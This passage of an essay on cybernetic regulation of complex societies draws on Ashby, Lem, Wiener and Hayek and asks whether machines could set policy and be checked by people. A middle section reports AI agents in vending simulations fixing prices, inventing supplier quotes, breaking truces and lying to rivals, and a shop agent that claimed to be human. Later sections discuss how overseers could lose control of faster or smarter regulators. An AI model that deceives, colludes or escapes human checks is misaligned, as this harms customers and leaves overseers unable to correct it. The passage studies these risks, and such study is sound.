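| Structural elements | 452,400 | 828,100 | 83% | 120,600 | 161,400 | 34% |
| Cross-references | 58,000 | 88,600 | 53% | 76,900 | 139,100 | 81% |

A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 117 days to read the American statutes as they stood in 1994, and about 177 days for those of 2018. Hardly anyone needs to read them all, because specialists such as tax lawyers and benefits officers each work with their own part. The extra cross-references and subdivisions make this division of labour harder, because people applying one rule must more often combine it with rules from other parts.

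Statutes on social welfare and financial regulation grew fastest in both countries. Katz and colleagues conclude that the main driver was the expansion of the welfare state, along with the tax system that pays for it. If so, much of the growth reflects tasks that voters and governments chose to take on and could have declined. The study covers only federal statutes in two countries, and it does not establish whether changes in society caused the changes in law.

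*Measuring Law Over Time* (2021) covers the years 1998 to 2019 and examines both statutes and regulations, the detailed rules that agencies and ministries issue. Regulations increasingly dominate the American legal system, while statutes still dominate the German one. This difference between two advanced industrial countries suggests that complexity does not force every society into the same form of regulation.

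More recent research has not widened the evidence much. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of the scientific study of historical patterns, lists sixteen works on the evolution of social complexity. Only eight are quantitative, and six of those use Seshat, so they can't provide much independent confirmation of one another. One relates complexity to periods of climate cooling. Another examines the thresholds using the older idea of scalar stress, which holds that larger groups need hierarchies to process information. Researchers also disagree about what drives complexity. Some emphasize population growth and information processing, others emphasize environmental risk, and *Scaling human sociopolitical complexity* concludes that no single cause can explain it.

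None of these studies directly measures the variety that a regulator must match. To measure it, a researcher would have to choose a variable such as inflation, list the events that can push it out of range, and group those that call for the same response. A country of ten million similar farms might need fewer kinds of response than a city of one million people with a port, a stock exchange and a chemical industry.

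Much of what the studies count as complexity, such as layers of administration, writing systems and statutes, is also part of the regulator, because it helps a society respond to disturbances. A longer legal code may mean that a society has become harder to regulate or that its officials can now respond to more situations, and a word count doesn't show which.

An indirect approach is to reason back from success, as Ashby did with his ship. If a country keeps its prices, electricity supply and public order within acceptable limits for decades, its institutions must have had enough variety for that period. Failures are harder to interpret. A bank run may happen because officials lacked a suitable response, or because they had one and used it too late.

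### Societies that simplify

A society that cannot cope with its complexity may collapse rather than find a better regulator, an outcome the American anthropologist Joseph Tainter described in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). In his account, societies solve problems by becoming more complex. They appoint more officials, train more specialists and raise larger armies, all of which require taxes, labour and energy. People tend to start with the solutions that work best and use the fewest resources, so each further investment in complexity eventually brings a smaller return.

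Suppose a kingdom's first thousand officials organize irrigation and raise the harvest by 10 per cent, while the next thousand raise it by only 1 per cent. If each thousand consumes 2 per cent of the harvest, the first group adds five times what it consumes, but the second adds only half of what it consumes. The king may appoint the second group anyway because of a drought or an invasion. Eventually the kingdom has no reserves left for the next emergency, and some provinces would be better off without the kingdom.

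Tainter's main example is the western Roman Empire. At first, plunder paid for its conquests. When expansion stopped, the emperors had to pay for defending a vast territory out of each year's harvest. They reduced the silver content of the coinage, and from the late third century they enlarged the army and the bureaucracy and taxed the peasants more heavily to support both. Tainter argues that the end of the empire was a relief for some peasants. In later work he contrasts the western empire with the Byzantine Empire, which lost much of its territory in the seventh century but survived by simplifying its administration and its army.

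Tainter's theory of declining returns is difficult to test because historians rarely know what an additional official or legion contributed. Many of them also give more weight to invasion, disease or climate. Industrial societies have grown more complex for two centuries while becoming much richer, with the help of fossil fuels. Tainter accepts that a new source of energy can postpone the decline.

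Tainter's account implies that simplification is a real alternative to a more capable regulator, although it is hard to achieve on purpose. Germany deliberately reduced the number of its federal acts from more than 1,800 to about 1,550 between 2005 and 2011, yet the text of its federal law grew by almost two-thirds from 1994 to 2018. Tainter's account also gives a reason to use machines that doesn't depend on the limits of the human mind. If a program can do the work of the second thousand officials at a tenth of the cost, using it saves money even if the officials are capable.

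### Prices and dispersed knowledge

The argument from complexity is weakest if it assumes that one mind has to regulate society, because no single mind has ever regulated a large society. According to the social brain hypothesis, human cognition limits the size of a coherent group. *From Pleistocene to Holocene* uses this hypothesis to explain why large permanent settlements were such a challenge. If societies needed machines as soon as they exceeded one person's capacity, the first cities would have needed them. Lem himself observes that no living person understands all the devices of modern civilization, although society as a whole does.

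The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known account of how this works in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He was writing against central planning, in which an authority decides what an economy should produce. He argued that much of the knowledge that matters concerns particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which house will soon be vacant. Such facts change constantly and lose much of their meaning when officials combine them into statistics, so no planner can have them all.

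Hayek's example of an alternative is the market for tin. Suppose a mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal. The price rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less tin or switch to substitutes. Hardly any of them need to know why the price rose, because each can combine it with what they already know about their own business. In Ashby's terms, a market supplies an enormous variety of responses without routing them through a central office.

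The Polish economist Oskar Lange had defended socialism against earlier versions of this criticism. In the 1930s, he proposed that a planning board could set prices by trial and error, raising them when goods ran short and lowering them when stocks piled up. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), published after his death, he asked "so what's the trouble?" and wrote that his reply had become much simpler, because planners could now put the equations into a computer and have the solution in less than a second. He described the market as a calculating device from before the electronic age. But he admitted that an economy might be too complex for the computers available. He expected computers to be most useful for planning long-term investment, which he thought markets did badly.

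In his essay *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), the American statistician Cosma Shalizi estimated how long a computer would take to plan the Soviet economy. He treated planning as linear programming, a method for finding the most valuable combination of outputs that limited resources allow. With standard algorithms, the work grows roughly with the number of variables to the power of 3.5. Shalizi generously assumed that a computer could solve a problem with about 12,000 variables in one second. The Soviet economy is said to have had about 12 million products, a thousand times as many, so the calculation would take 1,000^3.5 seconds, or roughly a thousand years.

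A computer a million times faster would need about nine hours. But bread in Moscow today can't replace bread in Vladivostok next month, and if the plan distinguished a hundred combinations of place and date for every product, that computer would need about 10,000 years.

These figures depend on how closely the parts of the economy are connected. Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell argued in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993) that most products require only a few direct inputs, and that planners could use this to find good approximations quickly. If the work grew only in proportion to the number of products, Shalizi's thousand years would shrink to about 17 minutes. A plan also doesn't have to be the best possible one, since markets don't find the best possible allocation either. Computing time alone therefore cannot settle the dispute. Shalizi also stresses that someone has to decide how much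 each output is worth, and faster computers would not resolve people's disagreements about that.

### What AI changes in the planning debate

Hayek assumed that local knowledge stays with the people who have it. Records of purchases, deliveries and machine performance now capture much of it, and machine learning can find patterns in them that nobody has put into words. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue that AI may favour centralization because it turns local know-how into something that others can own and move, and because it lets a central office process more information. A retail chain that forecasts demand in each of its shops can leave its shop managers with fewer decisions to make than shop managers had in 1945.

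Other parts of Hayek's argument are less affected. Retailers learn from data produced by customers spending their own money and suppliers competing with one another. A planner who abolished the market would lose this data. Hayek later added that competition also creates new knowledge. Nobody knows how cheaply a firm could make a product until someone has a reason to try. Firms may also mislead a planner who sets their targets, for instance by understating how much they can produce, and a better computer does not make their reports more honest.

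Even if AI lets a planning office model a million firms as they are today, those firms can use similar programs to redesign their products, change their prices and anticipate the planner's next decision. AI would therefore increase both the planner's capacity and the variety of what the planner has to regulate. It is unknown which would rise faster, so AI does not guarantee that Lange's side will win.

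### Polycentric governance

Markets are one way of dispersing regulation. The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying others, which she and her husband Vincent called polycentric. A polycentric system has many decision-makers, such as towns, user associations, firms and courts. They are formally independent but take account of one another under some shared rules, and their territories often overlap.

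In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom studied people who share a resource that overuse could destroy. One of her cases is Törbel, a Swiss village whose inhabitants own their alpine pastures in common. A rule from 1517 forbids anyone to send more cows up the mountain than they can feed through the winter. No official needs to calculate how much grass there is, because each household's stock of hay limits its herd. Villagers can see one another's cows, and a local official can fine those who break the rule. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to have clear boundaries, rules that suit local conditions and that users can help change, monitors who answer to the users, mild penalties for first offences and cheap ways to settle disputes.

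Ostrom's research on American police forces supports a similar conclusion for cities. In the 1970s, many reformers wanted to merge small police departments into large ones. She and her colleagues compared similar neighbourhoods and found that small and medium-sized departments generally did better at patrolling and responding to calls, while larger organizations made more sense for crime laboratories. This pattern fits Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's argument that a regulator needs enough variety at each scale.

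Polycentric systems sometimes fail. Ostrom also describes fisheries and irrigation schemes that failed, and her successful cases mostly involve stable groups whose members can observe what the others are doing, which the billions of people who use the atmosphere cannot do.

### When dispersed systems fail

Climate change is a clear case of a disturbance that prices don't reflect. Burning coal harms people on other continents and people not yet born, but unless a government taxes or limits emissions, the buyer pays nothing for that harm. Hayek's manufacturers would use less coal if it became scarce, but the climate would become dangerous long before the coal ran out. In a 2009 paper for the World Bank, Ostrom recommended that cities, regions and countries act without waiting for a global treaty. She acknowledged that emissions can shift elsewhere, as when a factory moves to a place with weaker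 rules, and that a global agreement would still be needed.

Financial markets fail in another way. Before the 2008 crisis, many banks held securities backed by American mortgages and judged the risk small. That might have been reasonable for a single bank in normal times, but the banks held similar assets and depended on one another for loans. So when house prices fell across the United States, they all tried to sell at once. Each bank had been able to learn little from prices about how fragile the whole system was. Central banks and finance ministries had to intervene, which suggests that dispersed regulators sometimes need the support of a larger one.

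Such failures weaken the objection to the argument from complexity without defeating it. They show that dispersed human regulation can be inadequate, but not that a central machine would have done better, since it would have needed data on the banks' debts to one another that no authority had collected. For climate change, the main thing missing is agreement about who should pay, which more computing power does not produce.

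Dispersed systems can also become heavily automated while keeping their outward form. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. An automated program had begun selling a large number of futures contracts, and high-speed trading programs bought and sold many of them among themselves. The fall stopped after an automatic rule suspended trading in the futures for five seconds. Firms had adopted trading programs one at a time, without anyone putting a machine in charge of the market. At the speed those programs traded, a simple automatic pause was more useful than any human decision.

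If shippers, estate agents and tin buyers all leave their choices to programs, prices may go on coordinating them as Hayek described. How well this works will depend on how different the programs are. A thousand firms that rely on the same model may all make the same mistake on the same day, and the market would then have far less variety than the number of firms suggests.

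## Can people set the goals and leave the rest to a machine?

People might keep control of the purpose of regulation by saying what kind of society they want, and leave machines to find a way to bring it about. Ashby's *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956) is the classic proposal of this kind. Ashby warns on the first page, "We have built a civilization beyond our understanding", and his main concern in the paper is social and economic problems.

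Ashby saw no hope in waiting for a genius, because intelligence tests had found few people with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200. The Romans might have tried to breed stronger slaves for heavy engineering work, he remarked, but the steam engine added far more to human strength. A workman with a thousand horsepower controls about ten thousand times the power of his own muscles. Multiplying an IQ of 100 by the same ratio would give an IQ of a million.

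### Selection in two stages

For Ashby, solving a problem means selecting the right answer from the possible ones. Producing possible answers is easy. He calculates that if we read each air molecule's left and right turns as a code, the molecules in one cubic centimetre produce cos²x + sin²x = 1 more than a hundred thousand times a second. They also produce every false equation of the same length. A mathematician's skill lies in rejecting the false ones, so an intelligence amplifier has to amplify selection.

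Ashby answers the old objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it select by showing that a small choice can set off a much larger one. In his example, someone who wants to telephone a plumber knows two, Brown and Green, and decides on Green, a 1-bit choice. A secretary then picks out Green's number from the 50,000 in the directory, a selection of log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits. In the same way, a stoker's shovelling releases far more energy than he puts in.

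In a social problem, people make the small choice by stating what they want. In Ashby's example, they ask for a way of organizing society that will stay stable with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than 10 crimes of violence a week and at least £500 a year for every family. The machine then looks for one among all the ways the society could be organized.

### Selection by equilibrium

The machine does not need a theory of society to do this. Ashby connects two systems, the economy and a solver, so that each affects the other. The pair can come to rest only if both systems are at rest, so either one can keep the other from settling. The designer builds the solver to rest only when the three conditions hold. Until then, it keeps sending random changes into the economy. If the pair ever settles, the conditions must hold.

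In an exercise from *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a couple decides to keep having children until they have a boy. They can't control the sex of any child, but their stopping rule ensures that a completed family includes a boy. The solver works on the same principle, which the book describes as hunting for a desirable state and sticking to it.

Ashby had already built a small machine of this kind, the homeostat, in 1948. It consisted of four Royal Air Force bomb control units, each with a magnetic needle, wired so that each unit affected the others. When the needles strayed from their central positions, switches kept changing the connections to values from a table of random numbers until all four needles were stable in the centre again. There were about 300,000 possible combinations, and Ashby had not worked out which would succeed. A bystander could change the settings at random, and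 the machine would search for a new combination that worked. Ashby called such a system ultrastable because it can change its own connections to recover its stability.

Random search can take a very long time. Suppose an economic plan has a thousand components, each with a hundred possible values. Trying every combination at one a second would take about 10¹⁹⁹³ years, and a computer that made a million trials every microsecond would hardly help. But if planners could set each component independently, they would need only 100,000 trials, which would take a little over a day. Ashby expected real economies to fall between these extremes, because many of their parts affect one another only some of the time.

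He also suggested searching in a model, as the astronomers Le Verrier and Adams did when they found Neptune by calculation rather than by sweeping the sky with a telescope. This is safer as well as faster. In the basic design, the solver acts on the real economy, so every trial is an experiment on the population. A bad combination that would only make the homeostat's needles swing for a while could cause a famine in a real country. Searching in a model avoids this risk, though the answer may be wrong if the model is inaccurate.

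### What the three conditions leave open

Ashby's theorem shows that the conditions hold if the search ends, but not that the search will end. If no possible organization of society satisfies all three conditions, the solver will keep disturbing the economy indefinitely.

The plumber example also makes the scheme look safer than it is. Green has one telephone number, so the secretary makes no decision that the caller could regret, but many different societies could meet the three social conditions. Suppose a country could organize itself in 2⁴⁰ ways, or about a trillion, and that one in a thousand of these meets the conditions. That leaves about a billion, and the solver stops at the first one it reaches. People have then supplied about 10 of the 40 bits needed to select a society, and chance has supplied the rest. The result might be a prosperous democracy, or a police state in which labour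 camps abolish unemployment and a curfew keeps violent crime down.

Ashby's theory doesn't fill this gap, because it takes the regulator's goals as given from outside. People could name more conditions, and Lem considers what would happen if they did in *Summa Technologiae*.

### Beer's steel mill

Lem's first case is a factory. The British cyberneticist Stafford Beer, who later worked for the government of Chile, had proposed a "homeostatic corporation" and worked out the example of a steel mill in detail. The mill's "brain" would keep production efficient despite changes in the supply of labour, ore and coal, in the demand for steel and in the mill itself. After each disturbance, the brain would reorganize the mill until balance returned, as the homeostat does with its needles.

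Beer modelled the mill on a living organism, whose only criterion of value is survival. Some experts objected that it lacked "religion". Lem asks whether such a mill has the right to devour its competitors, and whether it should maximize output or profit. He also asks whether it should turn itself into a plastics factory if the world stopped needing steel.

Beer proposed that a board of owners make the general decisions and the brain only carry them out. Lem thinks this only appears to keep moral questions out of the machine. The brain will still lay off workers or cut their pay when the best organization of the mill requires it. If a manager has to approve every such step, the mill no longer regulates itself. Without that approval, one mill might do its job so well that it bankrupts all its rivals and brings down the country's economy.

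Extra conditions help only in part. A labour law written into every mill's program would protect the workers, but Lem warns that it might make the mills treat competitors or foreign producers more harshly. He adds that a machine programmed to consider workers and rivals is a different device from one programmed to serve only its own mill, and produces less efficiently. Competing owners would then have a reason to buy the machine that serves only the mill.

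### The dangers of electrocracy

The natural remedy is to place another machine above the mills to make them respect labour law, compete fairly and reduce unemployment. Lem calls this arrangement electrocracy. The master regulator would learn from its mistakes, so it might lead the country through a series of terrible crises before it worked well.

Suppose the machine has balanced the economy and then predicts that population growth will lower the standard of living. It decides to add a chemical to the drinking water that is harmless to health but makes women fertile on fewer days of the year. The plan would have to be secret, since people who knew might drink from rivers and wells instead. In this case the safeguards work, because the machine's program makes it publish all its plans and a human advisory board stops this one.

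The machine then looks for less direct methods. Lem imagines a medicine that prevents tooth decay but also causes a genetic mutation. The mutation does nothing by itself, but it lowers fertility when combined with another mutation, caused by a popular baldness remedy. The machine has no information about genes. It finds only that population growth slows as more people use the tooth medicine, and reports this to the board. The board's scientists test the medicine on animals, which don't use baldness remedies, and find no effect on fertility. So the machine promotes the medicine and the birth rate falls, though nobody has hidden anything or broken a rule. Lem suggests that prosperity achieved this way might, in a hundred years, leave every sixth child with a short tail. It might also make people generally less intelligent, because intelligent people are harder to regulate.

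The biology is fanciful, and Lem concedes that the example is primitive. It also depends on luck, because most correlations aren't causes, and a machine that acted on them would often achieve nothing. But he could point to thalidomide, a sedative that doctors had recently given to pregnant women as safe and that caused severe birth defects. Today's drug regulators would test the tooth medicine on people and might notice the fall in births, but they would still have to decide which of the enormous number of drug combinations to study.

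### Lem's objections and his alternative

Lem gives three reasons for rejecting such a machine. One is that a regulator has to work with the society it is given. If private ownership is untouchable, for example, the machine can choose only among policies that preserve it, and the only policy that prevents booms and slumps may be force. Lem compares the resulting stability to that of a collapsing building held together with iron clamps.

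A second reason is that people want to know about their society as a whole, while the parts of a machine or an organism need only the information that lets them do their own work. Lem thinks a ruling machine would tend towards cryptocracy, or government by secrecy. The machine's goals may also match the society's at first and conflict with them later, because societies change their goals.

Lem's remaining reason is that a society, unlike an organism, can change its whole system. It can reform its economy, or decide to explore space rather than redesign the human body. A machine built to keep one system steady is not suited to choosing another, and he thinks people want to make that choice themselves.

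Lem proposes a "cybernetic sociology" instead. Researchers would use machines to model societies in increasing detail and learn how they stay stable. They might find out how many rules and prohibitions a society needs. Lem believes that most past societies, especially the earliest, had far more than stability required. Machines could also take on separate economic and administrative tasks, but decisions about the society's direction "should always remain in human hands". Lem would therefore let machines calculate and advise on the largest questions but not decide them, although he also argues that people who supervise a more capable machine gradually lose their function.

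Ashby and Lem agree to a surprising extent about what such machines could do, but they differ about goals. Ashby's method requires people to state what they want before the search begins, whereas Lem expects them to discover much of what they want only when they see the results.

### Wishes granted literally

Wiener made a similar point in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) by retelling W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw". In his retelling, an English couple use a magic paw to wish for £200. Soon afterwards, a man from the factory where their son works tells them that their son has died in an accident and that the company is offering them £200. The couple have got exactly what they asked for, but they did not think to add that they didn't want the money if it meant their son's death.

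Wiener expected automated machines to follow instructions just as literally, especially when they could learn. A machine that plays a war game to win will pursue victory even if its own side is exterminated, unless the programmer includes survival in the definition of victory. He argues that technical limits have until now protected people from the consequences of stating their purposes badly.

He also explains why ordinary wishes seldom go so wrong. We usually pursue a goal in stages and compare each result with what we had hoped for, so "the feedback goes through us" and we can turn back. He writes that he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle that let him take over. For machine translation and medical diagnosis, he recommends mixed systems in which an expert criticizes the machine's work while it is in progress.

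### Pricing programs

Many firms now give a program the goal of profit and let it set their prices. Since about 2015, economists have been asking whether such programs might learn to collude, meaning to hold prices above the level that competition would produce. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarizes the best-known experiment, which Emilio Calvano and colleagues published in 2020. In a simulated market, they had programs repeatedly set prices against each other using Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error which action earns the most in each situation. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to cooperate and they could not communicate.

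Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, obtained a similar result with language models, which quickly reached high prices without instructions to collude. Seemingly harmless differences in the wording of the instructions could change the prices substantially. Fish and colleagues also studied how the agents treated situations that had not arisen in play, and found that concern about starting a price war partly explained the high prices. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* reports that language models in a simulated auction, given profit as their only goal and an optional chat channel, used the channel to form cartels.

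The finding about wording complicates Ashby's division of labour. A manager who writes "maximize long-term profit" has set a goal but may not know which phrase in the instructions determines whether customers pay a competitive price.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites evidence from a real market, a study of German petrol stations with a single local competitor. Profit margins rose after both stations had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. An inspector who examined either program alone might have found nothing wrong. This is a mild version of what Lem feared from rival steel mills, since the harm comes from several machines each doing what its owner asked.

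Collusion of this kind may be fragile. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, and found that high prices were harder to sustain when the agents differed in patience or in how much they knew about competitors' past prices. Most of the other experiments involve only two sellers, and collusion generally gets harder with more sellers. So the risk is probably greatest where a few sellers use similar software.

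### Machines that run shops

In some experiments, a language model runs a whole business. In 2025, Anthropic's *Project Vend* had the company's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's partner was Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. The instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, told the model to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

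The shop lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a report on the second phase, recalls that employees talked the model into selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss, and that it once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. According to The Decoder, newer models eventually made a profit, but they still made legal errors and customers could still manipulate them. Wiener had feared that machines would pursue a stated goal regardless of the consequences, but this model neglected its goal because it was too accommodating to customers.

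Andon Labs went on to open a real shop in San Francisco in April 2026, managed by an agent called Luna with a budget of $100,000 and the goal of making a profit. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna chose the stock and hired two people, but did not tell them at the start of their interviews that their boss would be an AI, and forgot to schedule anyone for the opening day. In August it dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the policy it had written itself, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). By September the shop had no customers and was losing money fast, according to a visitor's account in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Andon Labs is the staff's legal employer and guarantees their pay, which limits the harm the agent's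 mistakes can do them.

The same company's simulations produced more ruthless behaviour. In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It must handle stock, prices, complaints and what Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* calls adversarial suppliers, and it is scored only on its final bank balance. TechFeed reports that Claude Opus 5 led the table in July 2026 with an average of about $11,182 over five runs. That is far below the $63,000 or so that Andon Labs has estimated a good strategy would earn.

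In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can send each other emails, goods and money. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol won the July round with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with about $3,200. All of them were paying $1.50 for a bottle of drink. Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15 and then cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026).

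TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented quotes from competing suppliers, broke 11 truces with its rivals, and refunded customers a total of $8.54 in six Arena runs. It noted that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed price floors and a division of products among the sellers anyway. Unlike the monkey's paw, which granted the couple's wishes with no information about what they had left unspoken, Opus 5 had identified the unstated condition and then worked around it. A longer list of conditions may therefore not be enough.

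These simulations had no real customers, and scoring agents only on money encourages this conduct. The simulations suggest what a capable agent may do under a badly chosen goal. Results from the real shops suggest that agents in 2025 and 2026 were often not capable enough to do it.

The simulations also bear on Lem's claim that a considerate machine is less efficient. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), subtitled "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", reports that Opus 4.8 took part in fewer cartels than earlier models and showed none of their other deceptive tactics, but earned less. However, Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs' Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena with clean tactics. Altman was praising his own company's product, but Sol also beat Opus 5 while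 breaking fewer truces, two against eleven. Dishonesty may sometimes help a model win, but it does not seem to be necessary.

### When revision comes too late

A defender of Ashby can reply that people don't have to get their goals right the first time. If the machine's first solution includes labour camps, they can add a fourth condition and let it search again. Governments already do this when they amend a tax law after people find a loophole. This is a good answer to many of the cases that Wiener and Lem worried about, because most bad policies do damage slowly enough for people to object.

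Setting the goals and leaving the rest to a machine fails when the harm becomes permanent before people can notice it, agree on a new goal and put that goal into effect. A central bank that has chosen a bad inflation target can change it within a few years, and prices will adjust. If Lem's advisory board discovers after thirty years what the tooth medicine does, it can withdraw the medicine, but the mutation will remain in the population. If the steel mill has already ruined its rivals, a new rule about fair competition won't rebuild their furnaces or bring back their workers.

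A goal will also be revised only if the people who can change it have a reason to. The owners of the two petrol stations can change their software's instructions, but they benefit from the higher margins, and the drivers who pay the higher prices have no access to the software. A competition authority could step in for the drivers if it could show that the software had raised the margins.

Even a successful correction may not last, so people who rely on revising a machine's goals may have to repeat the work every time they replace the machine. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena. In May, Opus 4.8 still took part in cartels, but less than earlier models, and it had largely dropped their deceptive and power-seeking tactics. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* then found those tactics again in Fable 5, another Anthropic model, which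 lied to a supplier about a competing offer and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

Wiener thought that fail-safe devices were useful against dangers people already understood, but of very little value against others. To gain time to deal with unfamiliar dangers, a government can try a machine's plan in one town before applying it to the country, or limit how much the machine may change in a year. Either measure would slow the machine's response to disturbances, and a faster response may have been the reason for using it.

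## Could people check a regulator that outthinks them?

Revising a machine's goals helps only if somebody can see that its decisions are bad. In "Doubts and Antinomies", a section of *Summa Technologiae*, Lem argues that people would lose this ability if machines regulated a complex society, even if they formally made every final decision themselves. Lem added at least part of the section after the book first appeared in 1964, since it mentions the Manhattan blackout of 1965.

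### The controller's dilemma

Lem expects machines to take charge of producing and distributing goods and of organizing research. He calls them coordinators. Local coordinators will sometimes conflict over which investment, research project or energy supply should come first, so larger ones will have to stand above them, up to a Planetary Coordinator. The obvious safeguard is to let people settle the conflicts and check the machines' decisions. Lem's objection runs as follows:

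1. Either a coordinator can consider more variables than a person can, or it cannot.
2. If it cannot, there is no point in building it.
3. If it can, a person cannot judge its results unaided and has to consult another machine.
4. If the second machine gives the same result, the person has only carried data from one machine to the other.
5. If it gives a different result, the person has no basis for choosing and may as well toss a coin.

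Lem writes that the human controller is "not really controlling anything; he only thinks he is". Consulting a third machine would only raise the same question.

Lem expects the machines to disagree even when they work properly. An economy has too many variables for an exact solution, so each machine has to approximate, and each may weigh conflicting needs differently. He compares them to chess players who face the same opponent and still play different games. Nobody could set weights in advance that would make the machines settle every possible conflict the same way.

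He also considers a law against building any coordinator whose results a human controller cannot assess, but dismisses it as "pure fiction" because a growing economy will need more capable coordinators and will therefore get them. That is a forecast about politics, and governments sometimes keep rules that cost them a lot. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, even though energy prices had recently soared. A ban on powerful coordinators would probably be harder to keep if rival countries had no such ban.

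### Theories too long to read

People can often understand what they could never have discovered. Children, for example, learn Euclid's geometry without being able to invent it. Lem considers whether people could follow a superior machine as pupils follow a teacher, but rejects the comparison because the teacher did not invent geometry either.

The machine he has in mind would go beyond Ashby's intelligence amplifier, which selects among options somebody has already laid out, and produce new theories, including theories of society. Physicists can study atoms, solids and planets separately, but a theory of society would have to cover individuals and masses at once, because sometimes one and sometimes the other decides what happens next. Such a theory would have an enormous number of variables.

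Lem compares reading a machine's theory to reading the chemical text in a bacterium. A biologist knows the language of that text, but the bacterium would divide hundreds of times before the biologist finished reading it. A reader of the machine's theory would have to learn its language first, and the equations might be too large for anyone to hold in memory.

The machine could simplify its theory, but Lem fears that each shorter version would still be too complicated, even after losing part of its content. He recalls the tale of a king who wanted knowledge. A sage brought him a library on a train of camels, then a hundred volumes on a mule, then a few large books carried by a slave, and each time it was too much.

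Lem does not prove that this would happen. Some huge systems have short descriptions that are good enough for most purposes. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but an engineer can predict a great deal about it from its pressure, volume and temperature. Nobody knows whether societies can be summarised in a comparable way, and social scientists have not found such a summary in two centuries of work.

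The king in the tale also reads alone, but a group can share the work of checking a long argument. Mathematicians did this with the theorem that classifies the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its original proof fills more than ten thousand pages in several hundred articles by about a hundred authors. Probably no single person has checked all of it, but the profession as a whole accepts it. Groups can also miss gaps. Mathematicians announced that the proof was complete in the early 1980s, but one part was missing until 2004, when Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published more than a thousand pages to supply it.

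### Control that comes too late

People may lose control of a machine even if they can understand it. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, accepted that people might eventually fully understand any machine they made, but perhaps only long after it had finished its task. Even a driver who understands his car well will hit a wall if he reacts too slowly. A machine only needs to be faster than its operators, not more intelligent, to escape their control in this way.

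Wiener compares the operators to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because their muscles and tendons send no information about the body's position. An operator with a working off-switch but no timely information is in a similar state. In another of Wiener's examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

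People checking a regulator have to act before the harm becomes permanent, as they do when they revise a machine's goals. A faster machine leaves them less time, and a more complicated one takes them longer to understand. Machines that learn make both problems worse. Wiener describes programs for checkers (draughts) that, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, could beat the person who had programmed them. He thought such techniques left the designer without an effective understanding of how the machine reached its conclusions.

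Wiener saw a contradiction in wanting a machine to be both clever and obedient. A Roman who owned a Greek philosopher wanted a slave intelligent enough to help him, and Wiener supposed that many such slaves came to dominate their masters.

People can keep up without thinking faster if they set limits beforehand. The factory owner could have the machines stop when the warehouse is full, much as an automatic rule halted trading during the 2010 fall in share prices. He would not need to react quickly, but the limit, like Wiener's fail-safe devices, would protect only against dangers he had foreseen.

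### When checking is easier than finding

In 1903, the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed a meeting of colleagues that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on a blackboard. Finding those factors had reportedly taken him the Sundays of three years, but anyone in the room could check the result in minutes. For problems like Cole's, a person who could not have found a result can still judge it, contrary to what Lem's third step assumes.

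Some planning problems have the same property. Suppose a factory has 100 days of labour and 150 tonnes of steel. A pump is worth 3 and takes one day and two tonnes, while a valve is worth 2 and takes one day and one tonne. A machine recommends making 50 pumps and 50 valves, worth 250 in total, and claims that no other plan is worth more.

To prove this, the machine needs to give only two prices, 1 for a day of labour and 1 for a tonne of steel. At these prices, the labour and steel in a pump cost 3 and those in a valve cost 2, so neither product is worth more than what goes into it. All the available labour and steel together cost 250. No plan can use more than that, so no plan can be worth more than 250, which proves the machine's claim.

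Every linear programming problem that has a best solution also has such a set of prices. Shalizi estimates that a computer might need a thousand years to find the best plan for the Soviet economy's 12 million products. But if each product needs a hundred inputs, checking a finished plan with its prices takes a little over a billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. The checking program can be short enough for people to inspect line by line. It is a second machine, but a much simpler one than the coordinator's double that Lem thought the controller would need.

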